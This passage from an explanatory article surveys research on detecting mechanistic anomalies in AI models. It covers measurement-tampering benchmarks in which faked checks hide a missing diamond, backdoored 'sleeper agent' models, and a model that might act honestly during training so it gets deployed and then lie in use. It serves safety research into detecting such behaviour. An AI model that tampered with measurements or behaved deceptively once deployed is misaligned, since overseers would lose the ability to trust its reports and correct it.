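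Llama had less separation than Mistral, which helps explain its worse results. But developers can't use S to predict whether a detector will work, because computing it requires examples of the anomaly. EleutherAI tried a substitute that needs no such examples, the variance of the model's output logits, but it explained only about a fifth of the differences in separation (R² = 0.21).

A high S also doesn't show why the activations differ. With Mistral, the local outlier factor applied to activations had an AUROC of 84.1% on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer, and 80.7% where they disagree. The detector may be detecting that the model reached the same answer by a different rule, as Christiano would hope, or it may be responding to something the Bob-like names have in common. The tests with new names make simple name recognition less likely, but the models had learned during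 fine-tuning which names belonged to which group, and their activations could represent that directly.

### Measurement tampering and backdoors

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, built tests closer to the diamond example. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced four datasets in which several measurements can all indicate success when the real outcome is a failure. One dataset consists of short Python programs in which a protector and a robber act on a vault, and three checks then look for a diamond. In one tampered example, the robber takes the diamond, a rock passes the hardness check, and altered code makes the other two checks succeed.

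For each version of this dataset, a model trains on 5,000 trusted programs without tampering and 20,000 untrusted ones. All three checks succeed in half of the untrusted programs, but the diamond is missing from one in five of these. The detector has to separate the real successes from the fake ones without labels. The other datasets contain stories about an AI that has to make a profit, texts rewritten according to complicated rules, and functions that may pass their tests and still be wrong.

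Roger and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary anomaly detection because a good detector must accept real successes that look very different from the trusted data. Most of their methods therefore also learn from the untrusted data. The most promising one looks for signs of failed tampering. For instance, if someone hacks only one of two cameras, the two pictures contradict each other. A probe can learn from such contradictions what tampering looks like inside the model, and may then recognize cases where tampering succeeded.

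Another method, closer to novelty detection, trains a probe to tell trusted successes from untrusted ones, on the assumption that tampered cases will look the strangest. It beat the simple baselines on three of the four datasets, as did the probe for failed tampering. On the stories, even the best method was far from perfect. On the functions, no method significantly improved on the baselines, perhaps because a function that passes only some of its tests may contain an innocent mistake. All the examples were fixed in advance, so the benchmark doesn't test detectors against a model that tries to evade them.

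Christiano recommended backdoors as a simpler test. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a hidden trigger, so researchers know exactly when the abnormal mechanism is active. The detector only has to recognize a triggered input when given one, which he expects to be far easier than finding a backdoor in a model without seeing the trigger. Researchers could make the test harder by requiring the defender to choose a detector before the attacker chooses how to insert the backdoor.

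Quirky models are similar to backdoored ones, with Bob's name as the trigger, and EleutherAI borrowed a detector from research on backdoors. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used simple probes to detect when "sleeper agents", language models trained to misbehave under certain conditions, were about to misbehave. Johnston and colleagues trained a similar probe to tell common misconceptions from correct statements, without using any answers from Bob. It averaged 64.2% on Mistral, well below the distance-based detectors and much worse than the original probes did on sleeper agents. The change from deception to misconceptions may be partly responsible.

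### When a good answer has an unusual reason

Suppose nobody tries to rob the vault in any of the trusted cases. If an AI later stops a thief with a clever new defence, the diamond stays safe for a reason that never occurred in the trusted data. Christiano acknowledges that his detector might flag this as readily as tampering. Vaniver, a commenter on the Alignment Forum version of the proposal, thought that in the typical important case, people would want a system to do things for unusual reasons.

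Christiano's possible solution uses two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. When the AI stops the thief, both sensors give normal readings because the diamond is still there. A thief who tampers with the sensors has to fake each reading separately. So the detector could look for the point where the causes of the two readings meet, and accept any new way of keeping the diamond in place. This too depends on having usable explanations, and Christiano had mostly set the idea aside until he had them.

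The experiments with distances have no equivalent safeguard. Distance from trusted activations doesn't measure whether a change is good or bad, as the safe Swahili conversations in MOOD showed. In an interview with Mark Xu, who worked on the proposal with Christiano, Filan (2023) introduced the link between mechanistic anomalies and bad behaviour as one of the proposal's core problems.

An unusual reason may also be hard to define. A model might answer honestly during training in order to be deployed, then lie once it is in use. Christiano hopes to detect the change, because different mechanisms would produce the honest and the dishonest answers. But both kinds of answer could serve the same goal, and an explanation that mentions only the goal would fit both equally well. To distinguish them, an explanation would have to include the model's decision about whether to be honest.

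Christiano thinks it may be enough, for some uses, to flag every unfamiliar case and have people examine it. This is realistic only if such cases are rare and can wait for review.

EleutherAI lowered the work's priority after the results with Llama and said it might return with a substantially new approach. Johnston and colleagues want tests closer to the tasks where people would use a detector, since results on Alice and Bob may not carry over. Researchers still use quirky models, though often for a different purpose. *MechELK* (2026) includes them in its tests of whether a method can recover correct answers that are stored in a model but missing from its output. *Split Personality Training* (2026) builds on the same line of research by training a second persona inside the model to reveal information the model contains.
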